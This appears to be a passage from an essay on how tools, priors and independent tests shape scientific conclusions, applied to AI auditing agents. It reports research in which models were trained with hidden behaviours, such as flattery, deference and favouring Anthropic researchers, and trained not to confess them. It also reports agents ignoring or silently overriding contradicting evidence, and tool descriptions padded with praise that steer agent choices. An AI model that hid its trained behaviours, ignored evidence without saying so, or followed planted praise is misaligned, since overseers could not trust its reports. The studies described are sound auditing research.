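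Perception research had already gone through a similar change. Psychologists had long assumed that a person hears a faint tone only if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed threshold. In 1954 Tanner and Swets proposed that the mind decides between "noise" and "signal plus noise" as a statistician decides between two hypotheses, by setting a criterion that balances false alarms against misses. They admitted that their theory appeared inconsistent with much of the existing data, so they can hardly have derived it from them.

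Gigerenzer's evidence that familiarity mattered comes from two people who had similar ideas too early. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published a model of perception with the same mathematical form as the later detection theory, but neither he nor his followers thought of adding to it a statistician who weighs errors. In the early 1940s Egon Brunswik described perception as the work of an "intuitive statistician", but his statistician calculated correlations. Experimental psychologists associated correlations with a rival camp and rejected the idea.

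These are only two cases, and detection theory also drew on radar engineering, so psychologists' own statistics were probably not its only source. Still, the match between Kelley's theory and the method his colleagues used every day is hard to attribute to chance.

### What else comes with the tool

Gigerenzer warns that habits from a tool's everyday use can enter a theory "Trojan horse fashion". Astronomers in the early 19th century provisionally trusted the theory and used significance tests to throw out suspicious observations, whereas psychologists in the 1960s trusted the data and used similar tests to reject hypotheses. If Kelley had lived 150 years earlier, he might have proposed that people discount observations that conflict with their expectations. The mathematics of the test gives no reason to prefer either version of his theory.

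He finds a similar problem in the research of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on errors of judgement. One of their puzzles concerns a hit-and-run accident in a city where 15% of the cabs are Blue and the rest Green. A witness who identifies cabs correctly 80% of the time says the cab was Blue. Kahneman and Tversky calculated the probability that it really was Blue from the shares of cabs in the city:

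$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.80}{0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.20} \approx 0.41$$

Participants' median answer was 0.80, which Kahneman and Tversky counted as an error. Gigerenzer replies that 0.80 is correct for someone who starts by treating the two colours as equally likely, and that another school of statistics allows answers from 0.28 to 0.82. Textbooks for psychologists had taught statistics as if every problem had one answer, and he thinks this assumption passed into the theory of how people reason. Someone who thinks 0.41 is the best answer can still accept that the claim "people neglect base rates" depends partly on a choice the researchers made.

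Once somebody notices such an assumption, they can test it. In another study, participants judged whether a short description was of an engineer or a lawyer, and seemed to ignore how many of each the pool contained. Those numbers matter only if the descriptions were drawn at random, which the instructions mentioned in a single word. When Gigerenzer and colleagues let participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, they no longer ignored the numbers.

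He does not conclude that theories inspired by tools are bad, and one of his examples was very successful. Astronomers used the bell curve to describe errors in measuring a star's position. Adolphe Quetelet, who had trained as an astronomer, turned it into a theory of society, in which actual people vary around an ideal average person. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann then reasoned that gas molecules might also be unpredictable individually but regular in large numbers, which helped to produce statistical physics.

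### Instruments that open fields

People have also developed physical instruments without the support of theory. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking points out that nobody understood how a microscope works until Ernst Abbe explained it in 1873, and that for a couple of decades English makers who relied on experience built better ones than Abbe's firm did. People built the electron microscope even though theory had convinced many that the beam would burn the specimen.

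However, a new instrument alone may lead to few discoveries. By Hacking's account, microscopists found few memorable facts before 1860, about two centuries after the first excitement about microscopes. The breakthrough came as much from new dyes as from better lenses, because most living matter is transparent. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat had banned microscopes from his laboratory, which was sensible at the time because they mainly showed distortions that the instruments themselves produced.

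The historian Peter Galison describes a similar pattern in particle physics in *Image and Logic* (1997). Some physicists worked with devices that photograph single events, such as cloud chambers, and others with electronic counters that gather statistics on many events. Each group carried its skills from one device to the next, and their traditions often survived changes of theory.

The philosopher Bickle (2016) goes further, arguing in *Revolutions in Neuroscience* that the field's revolutions of the past 60 years depended exclusively on new experimental tools. Thomas Kuhn had instead described a scientific revolution as a change of accepted concepts and practices after too many results fail to fit the old ones. Bickle's examples are recording from single cells, genetically engineered mammals, brain imaging (about which he is least confident) and the use of light to switch chosen neurons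 on or off. Electrodes and scanners also appear in the case against letting methods lead. The two positions are consistent on this point, because a tool can open a field and still mislead the people who work in it.

Others dispute how important the tools were. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* (2018) argues that they played a minor role in the field's paradigm shifts, and *Why have "revolutionary" tools found purchase in memory science?* (2023) challenges the idea that the recent revival of memory research was largely independent of theory. But defenders of tool-led inquiry can give up Bickle's "exclusively", because their case requires only that tools have often supplied ideas worth testing.

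### The argument and its weak point

The case can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Every hypothesis comes from somewhere, whether from data, an analogy, a tool or a guess.
2. Where a hypothesis came from does not settle whether it is true.
3. What matters is whether scientists then test it by means that could refute it.

Therefore, scientists may let their tools suggest hypotheses, as long as such tests follow.

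The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is questionable, because a scientist who gets an idea from a tool will often use the same tool to test it. Gigerenzer himself calls the line between discovery and justification artificial, since in his examples the methods of justification inspired the discoveries. If so, researchers have to check that a test is separate from the source of the idea rather than assume it.

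Detection theory does well on this point, because an experiment could easily have contradicted it. Suppose a listener reports a tone on 55% of the trials that contain one and on 10% of those that don't. According to the simplest threshold theory, false alarms are guesses, so the listener really hears half the tones and guesses "yes" on a tenth of the remaining trials ($0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$). If the listener becomes readier to say "yes" and false alarms rise to 40%, correct reports should rise to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 70\%$. Detection theory, with two bell curves of equal width, predicts about 88%. Experiments of this kind mostly favoured detection theory.

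Kelley's theory faced an easier test. By giving people information about frequencies, researchers could learn whether people use it when they have it, but not whether they make a similar calculation when they see one dot bump into another. The kind of data ANOVA requires determined the kind of test. *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2011) describes such relations between tools, theories and data in cognitive science as a circular dynamic.

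An independent test can share the original tool's subject matter, and even its theory, as long as it does not share the tool's errors. Bickle's account of memory research has a good example. In the 1980s many neuroscientists suspected that animals learn through long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons. Richard Morris gave rats a drug that prevents LTP. They had trouble learning the position of a platform hidden under cloudy water, though they could still learn to reach one marked by a visible cue. But the drug might have disrupted the same brain circuits in some other way, and giving it to more rats would not have ruled that out.

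Gene targeting, which can remove a single gene, offered a different way to block LTP. In 1992 Alcino Silva and colleagues reported that mice without the gene for the enzyme α-CaMKII had deficient LTP and learned the hidden platform poorly. A missing gene can also affect how the brain develops, but a drug given to an adult rat doesn't have that problem, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain both results.

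### Agreement among independent methods

The philosopher Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent methods produce it. Checking for robustness involves collecting cases of agreement, finding where the agreement stops, and explaining any failures.

Hacking describes a case in which an electron microscope showed small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. The microscope itself might have produced them, so researchers photographed the same platelets with a fluorescence microscope, which relies on an unrelated physical process, and used a tiny lettered grid to match the two pictures. The dots were in the same places. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer had expected to prove that they were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes. Researchers could conclude that the dots were real without knowing what they were,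 because it would have been an absurd coincidence for two unrelated processes to create the same false pattern.

Philosophers make the same argument for the existence of molecules, which Maxwell and Boltzmann had described with statistics. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* cites the physicist Jean Perrin's comparison of several ways to measure Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The results agreed, which would be close to miraculous if there were no molecules.

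The invented test for cause A shows how much independence is worth. One positive result raised the probability of A to 60%. If repeating the test reproduces the same errors, a second positive leaves it there. Now suppose a different test has the same error rates but makes its errors independently, so that, among cases where A is absent,

$$P(\text{second positive} \mid \text{first positive}) = P(\text{second positive}) = 0.20,$$

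and likewise, at 0.90, where A is present. A positive on this second test raises the probability to 87%, and a negative lowers it to 16%. If instead the second test repeats 60% of the first one's false positives, a second positive raises the probability only to 69%.

People often believe that methods are independent when they are not. Wimsatt's main example concerns group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups. Twelve mathematical models, built by biologists who disagreed about the idea, almost all implied that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade then found in experiments on flour beetles that selection between groups could overwhelm selection between individuals. When Wade re-examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, and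 five models contained all five. The models therefore provided much less evidence than twelve independent ones would have, although experiments on laboratory beetles don't establish how common group selection is in nature.

Scientists can also gain confidence in a result by relying on a process they have reason to think reliable. *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning* (2014), a review of a book by Robert Hudson, contrasts this approach with robustness. With the same numbers as before, a single test with a 1% false-positive rate would raise the probability of A to 97%, more than the two weaker tests together. Scientists can sometimes establish such reliability with a known specimen, such as the lettered grid, whose pattern is known because its makers draw it large and then shrink it. Where no known specimen exists, agreement between different methods is often the best check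 available.

### Keeping several hypotheses alive

Independent tests help only with hypotheses that somebody has thought of and is willing to give up. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist Chamberlin described how an investigator grows fond of an explanation as a parent does of a child. The investigator then notices the facts that fit it and neglects the rest, even while sincerely calling it tentative. Chamberlin's remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation from the start, so that none becomes the favourite.

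Considering several hypotheses also helps when several causes are at work. Chamberlin thought that the Great Lakes basins formed because rivers cut valleys, glaciers deepened them, and the earth's crust sank beneath them. Someone investigating only glaciers would have found plenty of real evidence and might have stopped there. Chamberlin also noted that each hypothesis suggests its own means of proof, so considering more hypotheses tends to bring in more methods.

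He admitted that the method can make people indecisive, and that a quick decision is sometimes better than an exact one. The method has another limit in tool-led inquiry, because a long list of hypotheses that all came from one tool can still leave out everything the tool cannot show.

### What this view predicts about agents

If this view is right, an automated researcher can safely get its hypotheses from its tools, provided it checks them another way. Agents with different tools should start with different ideas, but their conclusions should move closer together once each has tested its ideas in a way that could prove them wrong. Anthropic's agent did this when it got the idea about bottled water from the target's internals and then tested it.

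The view also predicts when menu bias should remain. Two tools that read the same activations may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them should count for less than agreement between one of them and the target's actual behaviour. Agents built on the same language model may share errors too. An agent may also never use an available independent check, or may run the check and keep its first idea after it fails the check. Keeping the failed idea would be a bigger problem for this view, because the agent would have had what it needed to correct itself.

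## The view that an agent's prior beliefs matter more than its tools

According to the third view, an agent's prior beliefs influence its conclusions more than its tool menu does. These beliefs are the probabilities it would give to different hypotheses before seeing any readings. The language model inside an automated researcher has learned from a great deal of scientific writing, including papers about other language models. So an agent that keeps an idea after a test has counted against it may have had that idea before using any tool.

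The invented test for cause A shows how this could happen. An agent that gives A a 25% chance beforehand should raise it to 60% after a positive result, but an agent that starts at 5% should only reach 19%. An agent that starts at 90% should still give A a 53% chance after a negative result. In general,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{reading})}{P(\text{not } A \mid \text{reading})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(\text{reading} \mid A)}{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{not } A)}$$

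and the tool affects only the last fraction. If an agent's prior beliefs are strong enough, most readings won't change its answer.

An agent can reasonably rely on prior beliefs, as careful reasoners do. It makes a mistake if it has no good reason to hold those beliefs about the particular target model, or if it gives a tool's reading less weight than it deserves.

### An agent that re-analysed published circuits

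The most relevant experiment on automated researchers is in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of circuits, which are small subnetworks in a language model that carry out particular tasks. Most of the parts are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Human researchers had already published explanations of the six circuits in the study, so Haklay and colleagues could compare the agent's explanations with the published ones.

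The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence that starts with Mary and John going to a shop and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The published explanation sorts 18 attention heads into six groups. For instance, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and "S-inhibition" heads keep them from copying the repeated name. Of the other five circuits, one performs the same task in a different model, and the rest compare years, form acronyms, recall an object's colour, and track which box an object is in.

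The agent studied one component at a time, using 20 example prompts. It had the logit lens, activation patching, a tool that shows which earlier tokens a head attends to, and a utility that numbers the tokens in a prompt. In each round it interpreted the latest results, listed several hypotheses and designed more experiments, often using sentences it wrote itself. To test whether one head responded only to acts of giving, it tried a sentence in which Sarah talks to Michael. Once the agent had described every component, Claude grouped those with similar functions. GPT-5 then judged which published description each of the agent's descriptions matched.

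The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. Haklay and colleagues compared it with a one-pass baseline, in which Claude received a fixed batch of readings from the same tools and had to explain the component immediately. The agent did about as well as the baseline. Both came fairly close to the human explanations, but neither matched them consistently.

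They also scored the groupings without using the published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. Both methods did better than random grouping and mostly worse than the human experts, and the agent again had no consistent advantage.

Choosing experiments may have added little because Claude already had a good idea of the answer. But a fixed batch of standard readings may also be enough for these circuits. The scoring also gave no credit for some things only the agent could do, such as checking whether a pattern held in new kinds of sentence.

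### Recall and informed guessing

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude, without tools or web access, what it knew about the IOI circuit. It correctly placed all 16 heads from five of the six published groups, and its only visible errors were two extra heads in one of those groups. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit but got more heads wrong.

People could easily have missed this. Claude didn't mention during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms, although one from the baseline called a head a "name mover". The explanations also contained mistakes, which one might not expect from a model that could list the heads from memory.

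Claude repeatedly said that it could not recall the published findings on the circuit that tracks objects in boxes. It still guessed that the model would link each object to its box, store the link, look up the box in question and copy out the object. The human researchers had reported broadly the same process. The guess did not identify which heads do what, and it is not very surprising, because there are a limited number of ways to do the task.

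The third view probably depends more on guessing than on recall. Most investigations worth running concern behaviour that nobody has explained yet, so the agent has no published answer to remember. But it can still start with a plausible guess about how a model produces the behaviour, then interpret its readings as details of that explanation.

### Mixing noise into the readings

To find out whether Claude was using its readings on the IOI task, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted them. They shuffled the numbers in each result, for example by giving each token's logit-lens probability to another token, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

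$$\text{reading} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

They tried $\alpha = 0$ and every level from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, running the agent and the baseline three times at each. Claude's accuracy barely changed up to 0.7 and fell sharply above that. It would have stayed the same throughout if Claude had been answering purely from memory, so the readings did matter.

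The reason accuracy held up for so long is less clear. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or found the real pattern despite the noise. Suppose the real result gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves that 0.9 to a random word such as "umbrella". At $\alpha = 0.6$, "umbrella" gets about 0.54 and "Mary" about 0.36. Over ten prompts, the top word would be a different random word each time, while the second would always be the correct name. Someone who had never heard of the IOI circuit could notice that. The correct name would still have a probability of about 0.09 at $\alpha = 0.9$, and would become indistinguishable from the noise only at $\alpha = 1$.

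The sharp fall is ambiguous too. It might mean that Claude never relied much on memory, or that it did until the readings looked too strange to fit what it remembered.

### The same tools as the human researchers

The agent had the same kinds of tools that human researchers had used to explain these circuits. If those tools make a certain sort of description easier to reach, both the researchers and the agent would tend to reach it, and they would agree. For example, a tool that shows where an attention head attends makes it easy to name the head after that place. The agent's agreement with the published explanations therefore can't show that the tools didn't influence its answers.

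The agent's instructions also limited what it was likely to conclude. They required patching experiments and told the agent to determine whether each component carried information about meaning or about position. In the one conclusion that Haklay and colleagues print in full, the agent reports that a name mover head encodes "positional/structural information rather than semantic identity". It also says that the head's specialisation in human names "makes evolutionary sense", because social interactions between people follow predictable patterns. None of the agent's tools could have shown that, so this part must have come from the language model, Claude. The tool menu and Claude's prior beliefs both seem to have influenced the conclusion.

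The agent sometimes disagreed with the published explanation, and it may have been right to. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. That is still far more than chance, and the original label described the head's role in the IOI task rather than in text generally, but the label is at best an incomplete description of the head.

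Claude also disagreed with the original researchers about 40 heads in the box-tracking circuit, which they had said fetch the correct object. In a test on 500 examples, one of these heads attended most strongly to the correct object 90% of the time and another only 2%. These disagreements are some evidence against the strongest version of the third view, because Claude couldn't have reached these conclusions by remembering the papers.

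### When the data contradict what the model knows

Taking away the agent's prior knowledge while leaving its readings intact would be a better test than adding noise. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* for agents that analyse biological data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells, such as which gene identifies a certain type of cell. For each question, they made versions of the data in which the evidence for the right answer was intact, missing or reversed to support a different option.

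Agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data and answered "PECAM1" anyway, calling it "the only option left". When the evidence pointed to a different answer, agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Zhang and Li counted a correct answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was missing and changed its answer to match when the evidence was reversed. By this standard, the score fell from 95% to 41%.

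Some of this stubbornness could be sensible, since a biologist who finds that a file contradicts a well-established fact might reasonably suspect the file. But in most of the runs where the agent kept its original answer, it never mentioned a conflict.

Zhang and Li then replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in ten of the tasks. The agents had the same tools and numbers, but could no longer use what they knew about particular genes.

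| Claude agents on ten gene tasks | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit for the original answer after its evidence was removed | 79% | 52% |
| Correct and grounded in the evidence | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy with the original data hardly changed, so the agents could already do the analysis. This is the strongest evidence for the third view, because the agents became much more willing to follow the data when only the names changed. But it comes from a small set of multiple-choice questions, and an agent can often eliminate wrong options without having a strong belief about the right one. As Zhang and Li point out, hiding the names also removes other cues to meaning, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

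Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the three Claude models but the highest grounded score, at 56%, compared with 35% for Opus 5.5 and 31% for Sonnet 5. Models that know more may be more inclined to answer from what they already know, but three models are too few to be confident of this.

A similar conflict between memory and tools occurs in ordinary question answering. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B relied too heavily on its tool in 44.3% of outputs and on its memory in 40.2%. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 35.8% and 37.3%. Neither model consistently relied on one source over the other.

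### How agents choose among tools

Prior beliefs could also influence an agent's conclusions by affecting which tools it uses. Several experiments have tested this by offering models tools that do the same job, so any strong preference must come from something other than what the tools do.

The order in which tools are listed often has a large effect on which one an agent chooses. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave GPT-4.1 two tools with identical functions and descriptions. It used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that two small OpenAI models chose the first of two identical listings about 72 percentage points more often than the second. But in an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time.

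Names usually matter much less. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) changed one part of a tool's listing at a time and offered the resulting versions to five models. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked whichever came first in 92% to 100% of trials. Input field names had a larger effect. Renaming an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of choices to between 1% and 10%, perhaps because the new name suggests an ID number rather than an email address.

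Tool descriptions also have a large effect. Faghih and colleagues added a sentence to a tool's description calling it the most effective for the purpose and advising models to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used that tool more than seven times as often as an identical one without the sentence. Wang found that combining several kinds of praise raised a tool's share by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as a checkable specification did.

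Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied seven models choosing among five interchangeable tools for each of ten kinds of task. They rotated the list so that every tool appeared first equally often, and measured how far the choices departed from an even split:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{5}\right|$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to tool $i$. The score is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if the model always picks the same tool. The models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37, which means 25% to 37% of their choices would have had to change to make the split even. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the user's request. Scrambling the descriptions generally changed the choices more than scrambling the names did.

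The same researchers tested familiarity directly by giving a small model, Qwen3-8B, extra training on about 3.5 million tokens filled with one tool's listing. The tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, and nearly all of the increase came in the first third of the training. This shows that exposure during training can create a preference, although the tool's share was still below the 20% expected from an even split.

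Models also have expectations about tools they haven't been given. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), when researchers removed the list of tools and asked six models ten times which tool to use, the most common answer made up 61% to 78% of responses on average. Models show the same tendency in programming. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) reports that they favour well-established software libraries and can overlook newer ones that would suit the job better.

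These preferences often disappear when the task clearly calls for a particular tool. When the task was to send a copy of an email to someone else and only one tool could do that, all five models that Li and colleagues tested chose it every time, even when it was listed second. In Wang's study, order stopped mattering when one tool didn't cover the right region or language. But GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, chose a tool whose numerical limit was too low for the job in 16% of trials, and in 51% when the listing included praise for that tool.

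Exaggerated tool descriptions can mislead stronger models too. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted decoys among an agent's real tools. On average, six commercial models chose decoys with inflated descriptions in 21.6% of the tasks that contained one. In one case, GPT-4.1 converted five miles to kilometres with a decoy described as "research-grade" instead of the ordinary unit converter. The share of tool calls that went to decoys of any kind ranged from about 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B.

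Only some of these results support the third view. Familiarity comes from training, but the agent's builders choose the order of the list and the wording of the descriptions as part of the menu. All of these experiments used everyday tools such as weather services and email senders. Choosing between two equivalent weather services doesn't change the forecast, but choosing between the logit lens and a steering vector could change what an investigator agent finds. Such an agent also seldom knows in advance which tool will matter, so it may often be in the position where order and wording have the most influence. If the menu is long, it may never use some of the tools, as happened in AuditBench.

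### What would separate this view from the first

On the view that prior beliefs matter more than tools, an agent's conclusions should stay largely the same if it is given a different menu of tools but keeps the same language model. Changing the language model while keeping the menu should make a bigger difference. The view that methods decide findings instead predicts that the agent's conclusions should change with the menu.

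*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), comes close to testing the second half of this. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific fields, using three language models and two scaffolds (the programs that prompt the model and pass on its tool calls). In their statistical model of which runs succeeded, differences in the language models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. In 68% of the runs they analysed, the agent did not use some of the evidence it had gathered. An agent that ignores evidence from one set of tools would probably do the same with another.

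However, both scaffolds gave the agents the same standard tools, so this experiment did not test the effect of changing the menu of tools. Reasoning ability also differs from prior belief, since a model can reason well and still start with the wrong expectations. Ríos-García and colleagues measured whether agents succeeded, while menu bias concerns which conclusions they reach.

Even a proper swap could be hard to interpret, because if both menus provide good evidence for the truth, a competent agent should reach the same answer with either, whatever it believed at the start. The swap is more informative when the two menus give different readings, or when the agent is wrong. If an agent makes the same mistake with two unrelated sets of tools, the mistake probably came from the agent rather than the tools.

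Prior beliefs should also matter less when the target's behaviour is unlike anything in the agent's training text. Hiding the gene names created something like this situation, and the agents then followed the data much more closely. A hidden motivation for putting chocolate in every recipe is also hard to guess, and auditors found it several times as often with an NLA as without one. That result is difficult to reconcile with a strong version of the third view, but it fits a weaker version in which prior beliefs dominate on familiar subjects and tools dominate on unfamiliar ones.

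## Does changing an agent's tools change what it concludes?

AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, is the most direct test so far of what happens when an agent's tools change but its language model and targets stay the same. Changing the tools changed what the agent concluded, though much of the difference doesn't show up in the overall success rates. Some tools made almost no difference, in at least one case because the agent seldom used the tool.

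### 56 targets and 13 sets of tools

Every target in AuditBench is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one of 14 behaviours into each target. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others need a trigger. For instance, one kind of target gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

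Each behaviour was implanted in two ways. In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had supposedly shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models confessed on about half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess. The milder method trained a model on conversations with the confessions edited out. The stricter method also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. With 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of discouraging confession, there were 56 targets.

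The investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target. In one configuration it had no other tool, and in each of the other 12 it had one more. Five of the 12 added tools were white-box: an SAE, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering vector. Another four were black-box: prefilling, a set of Petri transcripts, text completion and user sampling. In text completion, the target continues raw text without any chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Both can reveal things that the target learned to hide only when answering as an assistant.

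The remaining three tools were "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, text completion and user sampling. The agent could give a hint about what to look for, and a helper model then wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts. The tool ran them all and returned the target's responses together.

The full design has 16 runs for every combination of target and tools, or $56 \times 13 \times 16 = 11{,}648$ runs in total. A run succeeded if another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged that at least one of the agent's ten guesses captured the implanted behaviour.

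| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, text completion or user sampling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The same agent was more than twice as likely to identify the true behaviour with the best tool as with the worst. However, the test was generous because the agent had ten guesses and succeeded even if it ranked the true behaviour last among them. The success rates also don't show which wrong behaviours the agent reported.

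### How Petri transcripts redistributed the conclusions

Giving the agent Petri transcripts lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. This small drop is a poor measure of how much the transcripts affected what the agent concluded, because the results for two of the behaviours are very different.

One is deference, in which the target agrees with users even when they are wrong. The other is a concern for animal welfare so strong that the target withholds information from users who might harm animals. Each behaviour has four targets, so the agent made 64 attempts per behaviour with each set of tools.

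| Implanted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to users | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Animal welfare | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Both together | 77 of 128 | 78 of 128 |

Across these two behaviours, the agent gained 24 successes and lost 23. The net change is tiny, but the total change is large:

$$\frac{24 - 23}{128} \approx 0.8\% \qquad\qquad \frac{24 + 23}{128} \approx 36.7\%$$

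An average can therefore stay almost the same while an agent's conclusions change a lot. Differences this big are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 64 runs. But Sheshadri and colleagues presumably chose clear examples, and the other 12 behaviours may have changed less. Subtracting these two examples from the overall figures suggests that the agent found the other 12 in about 31% of runs with chat alone and 26% with Petri.

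How the transcripts were produced and selected probably explains part of the pattern. Petri ran 106 standard scenarios three times on each target, which produced about 318 conversations. A judge model scored them, and the agent could read the 50 that scored highest for being concerning or bizarre. The conversations lasted up to 15 turns, which gave a target many opportunities to give in to a user and made deference easier to notice. Most of the scenarios involve high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, so a refusal to explain how to trap a fox might never come up, or might look merely cautious and miss the top 50.

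The agent could still have found the animal-welfare behaviour by chatting, but it asked only about a third as many questions in runs where it read the Petri summaries. In half of those runs, it used some of its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which almost never came up in runs with chat alone. Self-preservation was always a false lead, because it is not one of the 14 implanted behaviours.

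The additional successes with deference are what a good tool should produce, because the transcripts contained real evidence of the behaviour. The lost successes with animal welfare are harder to justify. With chat alone, the agent found that behaviour 94% of the time, and it still had the chat tool after Petri was added. The summaries didn't count towards its token limit, so a careful reasoner could have looked through them and then gone back to asking questions. The 23 lost successes are therefore good evidence of menu bias, because the agent, the targets and the time allowed were the same, and the conclusions got worse in a direction that the added tool can explain.

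The agent neglected a behaviour it could easily have found, despite instructions that should have provided some protection. They told it to keep several hypotheses active, as Chamberlin recommended, and to compare each suspected trigger with close alternatives. Counting how often the agent reported self-preservation with each set of tools would measure the bias more directly than success rates do.

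### False leads and useful ones

Steering towards honesty had the worst results of any tool. Models steered this way often admitted to problems they didn't have, and the agent then investigated the difference between the steered and ordinary replies instead of pursuing more productive questions.

The way Sheshadri and colleagues built the steering vector probably contributed to the false admissions. They used one pair of examples about a chatbot secretly designed to play down parents' worries about their children. When a user asks whether it is designed to dismiss serious concerns, the chatbot admits this in one example and denies it in the other. The difference between the two gives a direction that may represent honesty, but may equally represent confessing to a hidden design. Adding it to a model with some other hidden behaviour could then make the model confess to the wrong thing.

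The agent also couldn't avoid the steered replies, because this tool replaced ordinary chat with a version that answered every message twice, once with steering and once without. Every normal answer therefore came with a possible false lead. But this format can't be the whole explanation, because a second steering vector, based on prefills that draw out confessions, used the same format and did better than chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours on document-trained targets with the milder confession training.

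The SAE helped the agent when the implanted behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI. On the document-trained target with the milder confession training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE. It saw features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, then asked the target about AI policy until a bias against regulation became clear, as defenders of tool-led inquiry recommend.

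The agent found the behaviour even more often with other tools, in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. The SAE may have worked better on this target than it would on an unfamiliar one, because the target was among the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to choose the settings for their tools.

For the targets that praise Anthropic researchers, the choice of tool mattered more. The agent rarely found this behaviour with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling raised its success to 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another. When the targets wrote messages as users, they tended to invent people who said they worked at Anthropic, because such people had appeared in their training. The agent then tested the idea by comparing how the target treated people from different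 companies, which it could have done without the tool but had no reason to try.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator agent. In one test, they put the tool's output into a single prompt and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses at the implanted behaviour. In another, a judge model that had been told the behaviour rated whether a piece of output would help someone who didn't know it. Some tools did well on these tests but failed to improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

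Part of the gap is expected, because a judge that knows the answer can recognise a clue much more easily than an investigator can use one to think of the answer. The researchers also examined the agent's runs and proposed three causes.

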